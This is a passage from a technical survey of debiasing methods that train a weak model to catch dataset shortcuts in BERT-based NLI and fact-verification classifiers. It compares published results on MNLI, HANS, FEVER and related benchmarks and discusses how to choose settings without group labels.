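As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss. For larger q, the gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q, which shrinks it most for examples the network gets wrong. Nam and colleagues use q = 0.7. If the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on a shortcut-solvable example, the gradient on that label's score is −0.09 instead of −0.10. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.05 on a counterexample, the gradient is −0.12 instead of −0.95. With the ordinary loss, the counterexample's gradient is 9.5 times as large as the shortcut-solvable example's, so the network gradually learns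 the real task. With the new loss, it is only about 1.3 times as large, and because counterexamples are rare, they have little influence.

The main model trains on the ordinary loss, but Nam and colleagues multiply each example's loss by a weight that they call the relative difficulty score:

W = weak model's loss / (weak model's loss + main model's loss)

Both losses in this formula are ordinary cross-entropy. The table gives W early and late in training for two MNLI pairs with a negation in the hypothesis. The probabilities are made up for illustration.

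| Pair | Weak model's probability for the correct label | Main model's probability for it | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, early | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.36) = 0.13 |
| Entailment, early | 0.05 | 0.30 | 3.00 / (3.00 + 1.20) = 0.71 |
| Contradiction, late | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.50 |
| Entailment, late | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.00 / (3.00 + 0.11) = 0.97 |

Early in training, the counterexample (the entailed pair) counts more than five times as much as the pair that the shortcut solves. The second pair's weight rises as the main model catches up, whereas the weight 1 − p from a frozen weak model would stay at 0.05. Nam and colleagues designed the score with no settings to tune, to limit the use of human knowledge.

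Each batch trains the weak network first and then the main one. Losses on single examples fluctuate between epochs, so Nam and colleagues compute W from a moving average of each loss. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) proposes a different weighting for the main model, partly to avoid stability measures, which it argues distort the weights.

The method needs the amplifying loss to work. On coloured digits whose colour no longer predicts the digit, accuracy is 50.3% with ordinary training and 74.0% with the full method. When Nam and colleagues trained the weak model with the ordinary loss instead, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than ordinary training. They concede that the method still relies on some knowledge about the data. Someone has to judge that the shortcut is easier to learn than the task, and the training data must contain some counterexamples to the shortcut.

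All of their experiments use images. For text, the main evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained BERT with the method to compare it with Just Train Twice. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% with ordinary training to 70.2%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.8%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 58.8%, and average accuracy hardly changed. Just Train Twice did better on the worst group in both data sets but lost more average accuracy.

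Liu and colleagues tuned q for worst-group accuracy, and the values they chose help explain the small gains. On MNLI the best value was 0.1, the lowest they tried there. At 0.1, the counterexample in the example above still pulls about seven times as hard as the shortcut-solvable one, so the weak model learns much of the real task. On CivilComments the best value was 0.00001, which is practically the ordinary loss. The two networks then have similar losses on almost every example, all the weights are close to 0.5, and the method is little more than ordinary training. The gain of 1.4 points there is probably due to chance. The amplification that works well on coloured digits does not seem to have helped BERT, at least with these two shortcuts.

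Liu and colleagues also argue against joint training in general, because updating two models in turn tends to make training unstable. As evidence, they cite the experiment on bird photographs, where updating the error set every 10 or 20 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy. Updating it every 30 or 50 epochs gave 86.8% and 88.6%, compared with 86.7% for a fixed set. But they updated the set from the main model's own mistakes, so the experiment isn't a direct test of Learning from Failure, which trains a separate network to keep making mistakes that reflect the shortcut.

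### Taking the weak model from the main model's shallow layers

BERT-base has 12 layers. Earlier research had found that the lower layers mostly represent words and syntax, and the higher layers mostly meaning. If shortcuts are surface patterns, a classifier attached to a low layer could serve as the weak model, without a second network.

Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, put a small attention layer and a classifier on top of BERT's third layer. The attention layer gives each word a share of the total attention, and the classifier predicts the label from the average of the words' representations, weighted by these shares. The two models then influence each other in three ways:

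- If the weak model gives the correct label a probability p above 0.8, the example has a weight of 1 − p in the main model's loss. Otherwise its weight is 1.
- If the main model gives the correct label a probability below 0.5, that probability becomes the example's weight in the weak model's loss. Otherwise the weight is 1.
- Each word's representation in the third layer receives random noise in proportion to its share of the attention, so that the main model's higher layers have trouble using the words on which the weak model relies.

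The threshold of 0.8 protects examples on which the weak model is only fairly confident. The second rule keeps the weak model from learning hard examples too early. Without it, the weak model's accuracy on the FEVER training data rises from 70.8% to 85.7%, and the share of examples it gets right with enough confidence to reduce their weight for the main model rises from 16% to 28%. In one MNLI pair, one sentence says that a man's knees were bothering him and the other says that he was in tip-top condition. Recognising the contradiction takes inference. The weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.77 without the second rule and almost 0 with it.

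| | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Full method | 83.2 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 63.8 | 90.2 | 46.5 |
| No noise | 83.7 | 68.6 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 90.4 | 42.4 |
| No weights in the main model's loss | 84.0 | 62.8 | 85.1 | 57.4 | 91.0 | 36.7 |
| No weights in the weak model's loss | 81.5 | 64.6 | 83.9 | 60.3 | 89.3 | 39.7 |

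Most of the improvement comes from the weights in the main model's loss, and noise alone adds only 0.4 points on HANS. Leaving the weak model's loss unweighted hurts performance more than leaving out the noise, which agrees with Clark and colleagues' finding that a weak model is harmful if it learns too much. The PAWS score is still well below what always answering "non-duplicate" would achieve.

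In *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) first checked whether low layers depend more on the shortcut than higher layers do. They trained BERT on QQP with a classifier on every layer and split the validation data by word overlap. The classifiers on the first five layers were only slightly worse than those on higher layers on pairs where overlap gave the right answer, but much worse on pairs where it gave the wrong answer.

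Their method has no weights and no noise. A classifier on the fourth layer trains with the ordinary loss, which encourages that layer to represent the shortcut. The top classifier, which normally reads only the last layer's representation h₁₂, receives the sum of both layers during training:

scores = W · (h₄ + h₁₂) + b = W · h₄ + W · h₁₂ + b

Because the two layers' scores are added together, this is close to a product of experts in which the fourth layer acts as the weak model. The last layer has to supply only what the fourth is missing. Wang and colleagues block the gradient along the added connection, so that the top classifier's loss cannot change h₄ through it. At test time, they remove h₄ from the sum. When they left some of it in, accuracy on ordinary MNLI data rose slightly, but accuracy on counterexamples fell sharply.

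They also tried a regular product of experts with the fourth-layer classifier's probabilities.

| | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.3 | 85.9 | 64.4 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Product with the fourth-layer classifier | 83.6 | 62.6 | 78.0 | 68.0 | 79.7 | 59.2 |
| Added representation | 82.8 | 72.6 | 88.1 | 71.9 | 88.4 | 59.8 |

The product barely beats BERT on HANS, much as Clark and colleagues found when they took the weak model from layers 3 and 6. It also loses 8 points on FEVER and 11 on QQP, which suggests that the fourth-layer classifier has learned a good deal of the real task. The added representation does much better, though it is less clear why, since the two methods are so similar. One possible reason is that its matrix W has to suit both layers, so the fourth layer contributes less than it would through its own classifier.

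The method worked with any layer from the first to the seventh, though scores were slightly lower for the first two. It also worked with RoBERTa-base, a later model of the same size as BERT-base, raising accuracy on HANS from 73.5% to 78.1%.

The two shallow-layer methods can be compared only on HANS, where they score 71.2% and 72.6%. Ghaddar and colleagues used the first release of FEVER-Symmetric, but Wang and colleagues probably used the later one, since their baseline is 9 points higher. The PAWS scores of Wang and colleagues are also doubtful. Their test set has about 8,000 pairs, and the example they print, about a ship called "Captain" that "was broken up in 1762", looks like a sentence from Wikipedia, not a question. If they tested on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, their 26-point gain is not meaningful, because they copied the 33.5% baseline from Ghaddar and colleagues.

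### What joint training saves

| Method | Trained along with the main model | Removed at test time | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed capacity ensembles | A small network and two refitted classifiers | The small network, unless it is needed to rule out answers | About 1.3 times as long with BERT because of the refitting |
| Learning from Failure | A second network of the same size | The second network | About twice that of ordinary training |
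| Ghaddar and colleagues | An attention layer and classifier with 0.5 million parameters | Both, and the noise | No effect on training time, they say, but they give no timings |
| Wang and colleagues | One linear classifier, about 2,300 parameters for three labels | The classifier and the added connection | No separate model to train, but they give no timings |

Only the shallow-layer methods clearly need less computation than training a weak model first and then freezing it. They save very little compared with training the 4.4-million-parameter BERT of Sanh and colleagues, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation that the main model needs. The saving is large compared with Just Train Twice or with confidence regularization, which uses a full-size teacher.

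Joint training also removes the chance to check the weak model before the compute-heavy main run begins. With a frozen weak model, researchers can first measure its accuracy, read through its mistakes and calibrate its probabilities. A jointly trained weak model keeps changing until the end, so researchers who find that it has learned too much or too little have to train both models again.

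## Choosing settings and checking the weak model without knowing the shortcut

All of these methods have settings, such as the size of the weak model, how long it trains and how strongly it influences the main model. These are usually chosen by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data, but this works badly for debiasing. Sanh and colleagues compared ordinary training, the mixed loss and product of experts, and found that the three ranked in the opposite order on MNLI and on the HANS counterexamples. Choosing by in-distribution accuracy would therefore select the model that relies most on word overlap. Choosing the lowest accuracy wouldn't help either, because accuracy also falls when debiasing goes wrong.

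### How weak the weak model has to be

To test how the weak model's size matters, Sanh and colleagues replaced their 4.4-million-parameter BERT with larger ones, up to 41.4 million parameters, and trained BERT-base by product of experts with each. As the weak model grew, the main model's accuracy on the HANS counterexamples rose, up to a point, while its accuracy on MNLI fell slightly at first and then steeply. The table shows the two ends of the range.

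| Weak model | MNLI | HANS, overlap rule right | HANS, overlap rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| 4.4 million parameters | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| 41.4 million parameters | 28 | 3 | 97 |

With the largest weak model, the main model gets 97% on the counterexamples, but that score is misleading on its own. The main model would get almost the same scores on HANS by answering "non-entailment" every time, and its average over the two halves of HANS is 50%, the same as guessing. On MNLI it does worse than guessing.

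A larger weak model gets more training examples confidently right, and product of experts gives these examples almost no gradient. The main model then learns mostly from the few examples that the weak model gets confidently wrong. Most of those with high word overlap are not entailed, so the main model learns the overlap shortcut in reverse. The 28% on MNLI has a similar cause. Product of experts in effect divides the correct probabilities by the weak model's, so if the weak model is nearly always right, the main model moves away from the right answer.

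A fall to 28% is easy to notice. A weak model that is only somewhat too strong is harder to detect, because it might lower the main model's MNLI score by a few points, which successful debiasing also does.

The best size for the weak model may also depend on the shortcut. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) took five known shortcuts and trained a separate weak model for each, using only training examples that have that shortcut. Three are in MNLI: all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, or the hypothesis contains a negation. The other two are in FEVER, where a model can guess the label from the claim alone or from the evidence alone. They tried a simple classifier and five sizes of BERT as the weak model, and used product of experts to train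 BERT-base as the main model with each. The table gives the main model's accuracy on counterexamples to each shortcut, averaged over three runs. For FEVER, the counterexamples are pairs that a model can't classify correctly from the claim alone or from the evidence alone.

| Weak model | MNLI, word overlap | MNLI, subsequence | MNLI, negation | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
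| None | 28.6 | 14.4 | 77.2 | 82.5 | 88.1 |
| Simple classifier | 38.9 | 26.5 | 77.7 | 87.8 | 94.2 |
| BERT-tiny | 45.3 | 29.5 | 77.1 | 86.9 | 96.0 |
| BERT-mini | 43.0 | 33.8 | 75.2 | 86.8 | 95.0 |
| BERT-small | 40.7 | 30.7 | 73.3 | 87.7 | 94.4 |
| BERT-medium | 36.8 | 27.1 | 72.4 | 87.2 | 94.4 |
| BERT-base | 37.8 | 29.9 | 60.8 | 89.8 | 93.9 |

BERT-tiny, the size that Sanh and colleagues used, works best for word overlap, while the largest model works best for the claim-only shortcut. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no single size suits every shortcut. The evidence is mixed, because many differences between neighbouring sizes are smaller than the variation between runs. On word overlap, for example, the standard deviation is 3.2 points for BERT-tiny and 3.8 for BERT-mini. The clearest result is for negation, where no weak model raises the score by more than half a point and one of BERT-base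 size lowers it by 16 points.

In these overlap experiments, MNLI accuracy stayed high even with BERT-base as the weak model (82.7%, compared with 83.8% without one). This is probably because a weak model trained only on pairs with complete overlap can't learn much of the whole task, however large it is. Sanh and colleagues trained theirs on all the data, which is necessary when the shortcut is unknown, so using a large weak model is much riskier in their approach.

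Treating one shortcut can also make another worse. When Zhao and colleagues corrected only for the negation shortcut, accuracy on HANS fell from 63.1% to 59.9%, while correcting for complete word overlap raised it to 65.4%. HANS has no hypotheses with a negation, so it can't measure whether the negation correction works. Someone who chose settings on HANS alone would conclude that the correction does harm. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure needs known shortcuts, which may be very hard to identify in practice.

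### A rule that uses only the training data

Utama and colleagues chose their weak model without any challenge set. They tried training on 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 examples, for one to five epochs each. They looked for a model that was about 60% to 70% accurate on training examples it had not seen and that made more than 90% of its predictions with a probability above 0.9.

The search takes little compute. All 20 combinations together use 75,000 example presentations, about a fifth of one pass through MNLI. A few thousand unseen examples are enough to estimate both numbers.

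The lower limit on accuracy rules out a model that has learned nothing, which would get 33% on MNLI. The upper limit rules out a model that has learned much of the task, since a fully trained BERT-base gets about 84%. Weak models that other researchers chose in other ways also fall within these limits. The small BERT of Sanh and colleagues gets 67% on MNLI and 69% on FEVER, and the bag-of-words model of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues gets 64% on MNLI. The 41.4-million-parameter model is probably well above the range, because Turc and colleagues' 67.5-million-parameter version gets about 81%.

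The 60% to 70% range doesn't suit every task, though. QQP has two labels, so guessing already gets 50%. More importantly, in an earlier experiment by the same group, a classifier that saw only word-overlap features got almost 80% of the QQP training examples right. A weak model that learned the overlap shortcut equally well would score above the range. For a new data set, it seems safer to set the range between the accuracy of guessing and that of a fully trained model than to reuse the MNLI numbers.

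A more basic limit is that the rule finds weak, confident models, which may not rely on a shortcut. Such a model could reach 65% by solving the easy examples properly. The confidence condition also, by design, selects over-confident models, which Xiong and colleagues found harmful unless they are calibrated afterwards.

The annealing setting is a less clear example of choosing a setting without knowing the shortcut, because Utama and colleagues based their advice to use a minimum exponent of 0.6 or 0.8 on scores on PAWS, a challenge set for a known shortcut.

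Training losses give another signal that can be checked without knowing the shortcut. Utama and colleagues compared the losses of individual examples during the first 15,000 training steps on MNLI. In ordinary training, the easiest quarter of each batch soon had losses below 0.1 (a probability above 0.9 for the correct label), while most other losses were still high. With example reweighting, the losses stayed closer together. Utama and colleagues take unusually low losses as a possible sign that a model is using a shortcut, but they didn't use the spread of losses to choose any settings. Losses can also be low because some examples are simply easy.

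### Checking what the weak model has learned

Because the rule doesn't distinguish a shortcut from easy inference, someone has to look at the weak model's errors. Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 confident errors by hand and linked most of them to negation and word overlap. In one, the premise describes a man named Jon standing in silence, and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything". The label is entailment, but the model predicted contradiction, presumably because of "didn't".

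Such counts need to be compared with the rest of the data. Among the examples the model wrongly labeled as contradictions, 93% had a negation in the hypothesis. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found a negation in only 10.4% of the non-contradiction hypotheses across all of MNLI. The comparison is rough because the two counts are based on different lists of negation words, but a ninefold difference is hard to explain unless the model relies on negation.

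They also sorted the errors into categories known from the literature, and a reader without such a list will find the job harder. About 14% of the errors fit neither the negation category nor the overlap one. If the weak model had learned an unknown shortcut, its traces would be in that remainder, so it makes sense to spend the most time there. Reading the errors also turns up doubtful labels. In another error, the premise is a question about what explains the logical inconsistencies in a book, and the hypothesis is that nothing can explain them. The label is entailment, which is at least debatable. If most of the confident errors look like this, the weak model has probably learned too much of the task, and the main model will learn from annotators' mistakes.

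A weak model trained on 2,000 examples also depends on which examples it sees, so it makes sense to train several. One of Utama and colleagues' ten models never did better than guessing, and anyone can spot and discard such a run without knowing the shortcut.

Their comparison of easy and hard subsets does require knowing the shortcut, because hand-built classifiers define the subsets. They admit in a footnote that this may seem against the spirit of the method, but argue that it is needed to show that the weak models capture the intended shortcuts. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut could instead compare the remaining models with one another. If the models give high and low probabilities to the same examples, they have learned something that doesn't depend on the sample, although this could still be easy inference rather than a shortcut.

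One can also plant a shortcut and test the whole procedure on it. Sanh and colleagues added digits to 20,000 MNLI training examples and varied how often the digit matched the label. Once it matched in at least 60% of the examples, an ordinary BERT-base lost accuracy on data without a useful digit faster than one trained by product of experts. When the digit almost always matched the label, product of experts failed too, because too few counterexamples remained to learn from. Such a test can catch a bug or a badly chosen loss, but it is weaker evidence about natural shortcuts, which are usually harder to learn.

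After training the main model, one can compare its loss on each example with the weak model's, as Sanh and colleagues did. A low correlation suggests that the main model no longer fails where the weak model fails. But a main model that has collapsed might also have a low correlation, so the correlation is useful only alongside in-distribution accuracy.

All of these comparisons need several runs. Over six runs of the main model trained by product of experts, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.4 points on MNLI and 5.9 points on the HANS counterexamples. With the mixed loss, the standard deviation on the HANS counterexamples was 8.3 points. Two settings that differ by five points on HANS when each is run once may be equally good.

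### Where knowledge of the shortcut gets in

Many methods that train without a description of the shortcut still use one to choose their settings. Clark and colleagues' mixed capacity ensembles train a weak and a main model together. They chose the weight of the extra loss term on development data from the same distribution as their challenge sets. For MNLI, this data was about 4,400 pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Clark and colleagues call this "not an ideal solution", because some information about the challenge set enters the training.

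To limit this problem, they used one value, 0.2, for every task and did not tune on HANS. Tuning each task separately would have added between 0.7 and 0.9 points on three sets of digit images with planted shortcuts, and about 0.5 on photographs of animals. On MNLI and the visual question-answering data, 0.2 was already the best value. This suggests that the method isn't very sensitive to this setting, though the results on those last two data sets are weaker evidence because both were used to pick the value. No single setting of the adversarial alternative they tested worked on every task.

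Just Train Twice, which trains a second model on extra copies of the first model's mistakes, depends much more on such knowledge. Liu and colleagues chose all its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They then tested the effect of choosing by average accuracy instead for Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure, and CVaR DRO, which keeps training on whichever examples currently have the highest loss. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data.

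| | Waterbirds, settings chosen by average | Waterbirds, by worst group | CelebA, by average | CelebA, by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Just Train Twice loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, and Learning from Failure loses even more. In the left-hand column of each pair, every method is worse than ordinary training, which gets 72.6% and 47.2%. The comparison slightly favours ordinary training, because Liu and colleagues used group labels to tune it too. They found that tuning on average accuracy typically leads to weaker regularisation and longer training, which gives the model more chance to memorise the rare groups instead of learning a rule that covers them. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024)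 reports a similar pattern on CelebA, where many methods that infer the groups do worse than ordinary training when there are no group labels for validation.

Because both of these comparisons use images, one can only estimate the loss for text. Ordinary training has the highest average accuracy on MNLI and CivilComments, so choosing settings by average accuracy would tend to select it. Just Train Twice would then lose its whole gain in worst-group accuracy, which was 4.7 points on MNLI and 11.9 on CivilComments. The actual loss could be larger, for the same reason as in the image experiments.

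A small number of group labels can be enough to choose settings. Liu and colleagues cut the validation sets to a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of their size. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy didn't fall even at a twentieth, or 993 photographs. On Waterbirds, it was 86.9% at a tenth, or 119 photographs, and 76.0% at a twentieth, or about 60. That is an average of 15 photographs for each of the four groups, so a single photograph can change a group's validation accuracy by almost 7 points.

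*ShakyPrepend* (2026), a general paper on learning with many groups, found the same problem in a cleaner setting. With 26,000 training points, choosing settings by worst-group loss improved results for the worst group. With 260, it sometimes gave a higher worst-group loss than choosing by total loss, because the worst-group estimate was so noisy. One way to handle this noise is to penalise variation, and *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, does so by picking the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy minus its standard deviation across runs.

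For text, deciding which groups to label is a bigger obstacle than the price of the labels. In MNLI, a program can label the groups by searching the hypotheses for negation words, but only after somebody has decided that negation matters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, to use their method, practitioners must know about the spurious correlations and define groups accordingly.

Selecting models with group labels remains common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chooses the final version of every method it compares by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to work without group labels. This treats the methods equally, but their scores reflect the best settings, which someone without group labels might not find. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, notes that methods without group labels in training still need a small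 labelled set, either to select a model or to train one that guesses the groups.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Some proposals replace worst-group accuracy with something that one can measure on ordinary validation data. The simplest compares the accuracies of the labels. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, use a method much like Just Train Twice, except that they make the first model rely more on shortcuts. During its training, they add to its output a set of adjustable numbers for each example, one per label. These numbers can absorb the label of a hard example, so the network has less reason to learn it. They then remove the numbers, list the examples that the network gets wrong and continue training the same network with extra copies of them. To decide when to stop, they compute

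class difference = average of |accuracy on label i − accuracy on label j| over all pairs of labels

and keep the model for which it is smallest. If the accuracies on three labels are 86%, 82% and 80%, the differences are 4, 6 and 2 points, and the average is 4.

Li and colleagues prove that the class difference can't exceed the largest accuracy gap between any two groups. A small class difference is therefore necessary for equal accuracy across groups, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose a task has two labels, each with its own shortcut, and the shortcut solves 95% of the examples of each label. A model that gets 98% of those examples right and 20% of the others is 94.1% accurate on each label. Its class difference is zero, but its accuracy on the worst group is only 20%. A model that guesses at random also has a class difference of about zero.

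On four data sets, including MNLI and CivilComments, they report little or no loss in worst-group accuracy compared with using group labels. The CivilComments result is easy to understand, because most of the imbalance is between toxic and non-toxic comments, which is what the class difference measures. The MNLI result is harder to explain. The worst group after ordinary training, neutral pairs with a negation, makes up only about 3% of the neutral pairs, so raising its accuracy by 10 points would raise accuracy on the neutral label by 0.3 points, too little to notice among the other changes between epochs. If the criterion works on MNLI, it must do so indirectly, perhaps because a model that relies less on negation also predicts contradiction less often overall.

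A second approach guesses the groups. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, start from a model that has had ordinary training, and change only its last layer:

1. Divide the held-out data at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, take the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest loss for each label, and retrain the last layer on them.
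3. Split the second part into two "environments", using the ordinary model's predictions. The splitting method looks for a division in which those predictions relate to the labels as differently as possible.
4. Divide each environment by label, which gives four sets for a task with two labels and six for MNLI.
5. Repeat step 2 with different values of k, and keep the value with the highest accuracy on the worst of these sets.

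The environments only need to contain different proportions of counterexamples; they don't have to match the true groups. If counterexamples make up 5% of a label's examples in one environment and 35% in the other, a model that relies on the shortcut will do visibly worse in the second. Ghaznavi and colleagues found that these proportions differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points on data sets with a shortcut. They also tried a crude split, putting a layer with random weights on top of the trained model's features and separating the examples it got right from those it got wrong. Even this worked to some extent in several cases.

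This approach is weak because the same model supplies both the training signal and the test. If the ordinary model's errors come from hard or mislabelled examples rather than a shortcut, the last layer will train on the wrong examples, and the environments won't reveal the mistake. The evidence is also thinner for text than for images. Ghaznavi and colleagues report strong results on three image data sets for the version without group labels, but for the text data sets MNLI and CivilComments, they highlight a version that uses group labels to choose its settings.

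They do make a good case against relying on labels for a single known shortcut. They built images in which the colour and the type of a picture in the lower half both predict the label, and gave the methods group labels only for the type. The methods that used less group information reduced reliance on both shortcuts more. Choosing settings by a known shortcut can therefore favour a model that still depends on an unknown one.

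*NeuronTune* (2025) assumes that nobody has group labels, but it still needs them for the final test because it measures success by worst-group accuracy. In its comparison on image data, *SAGE* (2026) still sorts methods by whether they use group labels in training, only for validation or not at all. On images, the gap between methods that use group labels and those that don't can be small. DISC, the only label-free method for which *SAGE* lists a Waterbirds score, has a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%, compared with 88.5% for CnC, which uses labels only for validation, and 92.9% for DFR, which also trains on the labelled validation data.

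### A checking procedure

For a text data set with no known shortcut, these results suggest the following order of work. Most of it comes before training the main model, when mistakes are still easy to fix.

1. Train an ordinary main model and note its accuracy. Then train at least five weak models with different seeds, and discard any that are no better than guessing.
2. Check that the accuracy of the others lies well between guessing and the ordinary model. If it is close to the ordinary model's, use a smaller model or less data.
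3. Read a few hundred of the most confident errors. For each pattern that seems common, count how often it occurs in the rest of the data. If most of the errors look mislabelled or simply hard, go back to step 2.
4. Plant an artificial shortcut in a copy of the data and run the whole procedure on it. If the main model still relies on the planted shortcut, fix that first.
5. Calibrate the weak model on held-out data, then train the main model with a few settings and several seeds each.
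6. Reject any setting that costs much more in-distribution accuracy than usual. On MNLI, the methods that improved HANS or worst-group accuracy mostly lost between 1 and 4 points.
7. Split the validation data by label and by whether the weak model is right, and choose the setting with the best average accuracy on the worst part. This adapts the idea of Ghaznavi and colleagues to a weak model, and it should reject both an ordinary model and one that has collapsed. With a weak model at 67%, about 3,200 of the 9,815 matched development pairs in MNLI would fall on the "wrong" side, enough to keep the noise low.
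8. If step 3 turned up a pattern that one can describe, write a small challenge set for it and use it only for the final score.

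## How the results compare with debiasing that knows the shortcut

Researchers train a weak model so that they don't have to search for the shortcut by hand. Comparing the main model with one trained using a hand-built model of the shortcut shows whether this lowers accuracy. Utama and colleagues made this comparison on HANS for three losses and got nearly equal scores. Example reweighting scores 69.2% with a classifier built for word overlap and 68.6% with a BERT trained on 2,000 examples. In the same order, product of experts scores 67.9% and 68.5%, and confidence regularization scores 69.1% and 67.7%. Ordinary BERT scores 61.5%.

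They conclude that debiasing with a weak model works as well as debiasing with prior knowledge of the shortcut. The HANS averages reasonably support this, but the two kinds of debiasing differ more on other measures, and some of the published scores can't be compared with each other.

### The scores side by side

The main model in every row of the table is BERT-base. "First" and "later" refer to the two releases of FEVER-Symmetric, and a dash marks a missing score.

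| Method | Shortcut | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric, first | Symmetric, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 84.5 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 63.1 |
| Reweighting | known | 83.5 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| Reweighting, 2,000-example model | unknown | 81.4 | 68.6 | 87.2 | – | 65.6 |
| Product of experts | known | 82.9 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 66.3 | – |
| Product of experts, 2,000-example model | unknown | 80.7 | 68.5 | 85.4 | – | 65.3 |
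| Product of experts, small BERT | unknown | 81.4 | 68.8 | 82.0 | 60.0 | – |
| Mixed loss, small BERT | unknown | 83.3 | 67.9 | 85.3 | 57.9 | 65.7 |
| Confidence regularization | known | 84.3 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 60.5 | 66.2 |
| Confidence regularization, 2,000-example model | unknown | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | – | 66.1 |
| Mixed capacity ensembles | unknown | 83.3 | 64.4 | – | – | – |
| Classifier on BERT's third layer | unknown | 83.2 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 63.8 | – |
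| Bias experts | unknown | 82.7 | 72.6 | 85.6 | – | 68.1 |

The small-BERT scores are from Sanh and colleagues, except the 65.7% on the later release, which is from Jeon and colleagues. The row for the third-layer classifier is from Ghaddar and colleagues. Clark and colleagues measured mixed capacity ensembles on the mismatched MNLI data. Their ordinary BERT gets 84.3% on that data and 61.0% on HANS.

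On MNLI, product of experts lowers in-distribution accuracy by 1.6 points when the shortcut is known and by 3.8 points when it relies on a weak model trained on 2,000 examples instead. Utama and colleagues think the weak model marks more examples as solvable by a shortcut, which leaves the main model less to learn from. Confidence regularization keeps those examples and loses almost no accuracy, whether or not the shortcut is known.

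The two highest HANS scores come from methods that don't use prior knowledge of the shortcut. This may be partly because the known-shortcut scores date from 2019 and 2020, while the bias-expert scores date from 2023. Jeon and colleagues compared their new weak model with the older known-shortcut results, which no paper in the table had updated.

They also trained the bias experts for fewer steps to check that the gain on HANS didn't depend on lower MNLI accuracy. At 10,000 steps, the main model matches the mixed loss of Sanh and colleagues on MNLI, at 83.3%, and still does better on HANS, with 71.0% against 67.9% for the mixed loss. At 2,000 steps, it gets 83.8% on MNLI and 68.0% on HANS.

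These scores are dated because BERT-base is a small model by current standards, and better pretraining alone raised HANS scores more than any method in the table. Wang and colleagues report 73.5% for RoBERTa-base with ordinary training, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report 76.1% for XLNet-large. The table is useful for comparing debiasing methods on one model, but not for predicting how much they would help a newer one.

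### Copied scores and different baselines

Utama and colleagues trained their own unknown-shortcut models but took the known-shortcut scores on MNLI and FEVER from earlier papers. The known-shortcut scores for confidence regularization come from their own previous work, so the comparison for that method is fairly close to like-for-like. The other known-shortcut scores come from different groups, whose code, settings and random seeds may differ.

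This matters most on FEVER-Symmetric. Utama and colleagues give 66.2% for product of experts with a known shortcut, citing *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. That is almost 10 points above the earlier paper's own baseline of 56.5%, which Sanh and colleagues quote. Utama and colleagues instead compare it with their own baseline of 63.1%, so the gain appears to be 3.1 points, close to the 2.1 they get without knowing the shortcut. The 66.2% probably comes from the first release of the challenge set, while the 63.1% comes from the later one.

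Sanh and colleagues used a comparable baseline, and their result is less favourable to the unknown-shortcut approach. Product of experts with their small BERT reaches 59.95% on FEVER-Symmetric, up 4.8 points from 55.13%, and loses 3.6 points on ordinary FEVER data. The known-shortcut model reaches 66.25%, up 9.8 points, and loses only 1.5. Even allowing for a standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs of the small-BERT version, knowing the shortcut seems to help here. The known-shortcut model uses a classifier that reads only the claim, so it targets exactly what FEVER-Symmetric tests. The small BERT reads both claim and evidence and can learn many other patterns.

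Papers that copy Schuster and colleagues' known-shortcut result give different figures for it. Sanh and colleagues list it as 57.5%, Ghaddar and colleagues as 61.7% and Jeon and colleagues as 66.5%. The difference between the two releases explains the last figure, since ordinary BERT also scores about 8 points higher on the later one, but it doesn't explain the gap between the first two figures. Ghaddar and colleagues claim the best result on FEVER with 63.8% on the first release, but their comparison leaves out the 66.25%.

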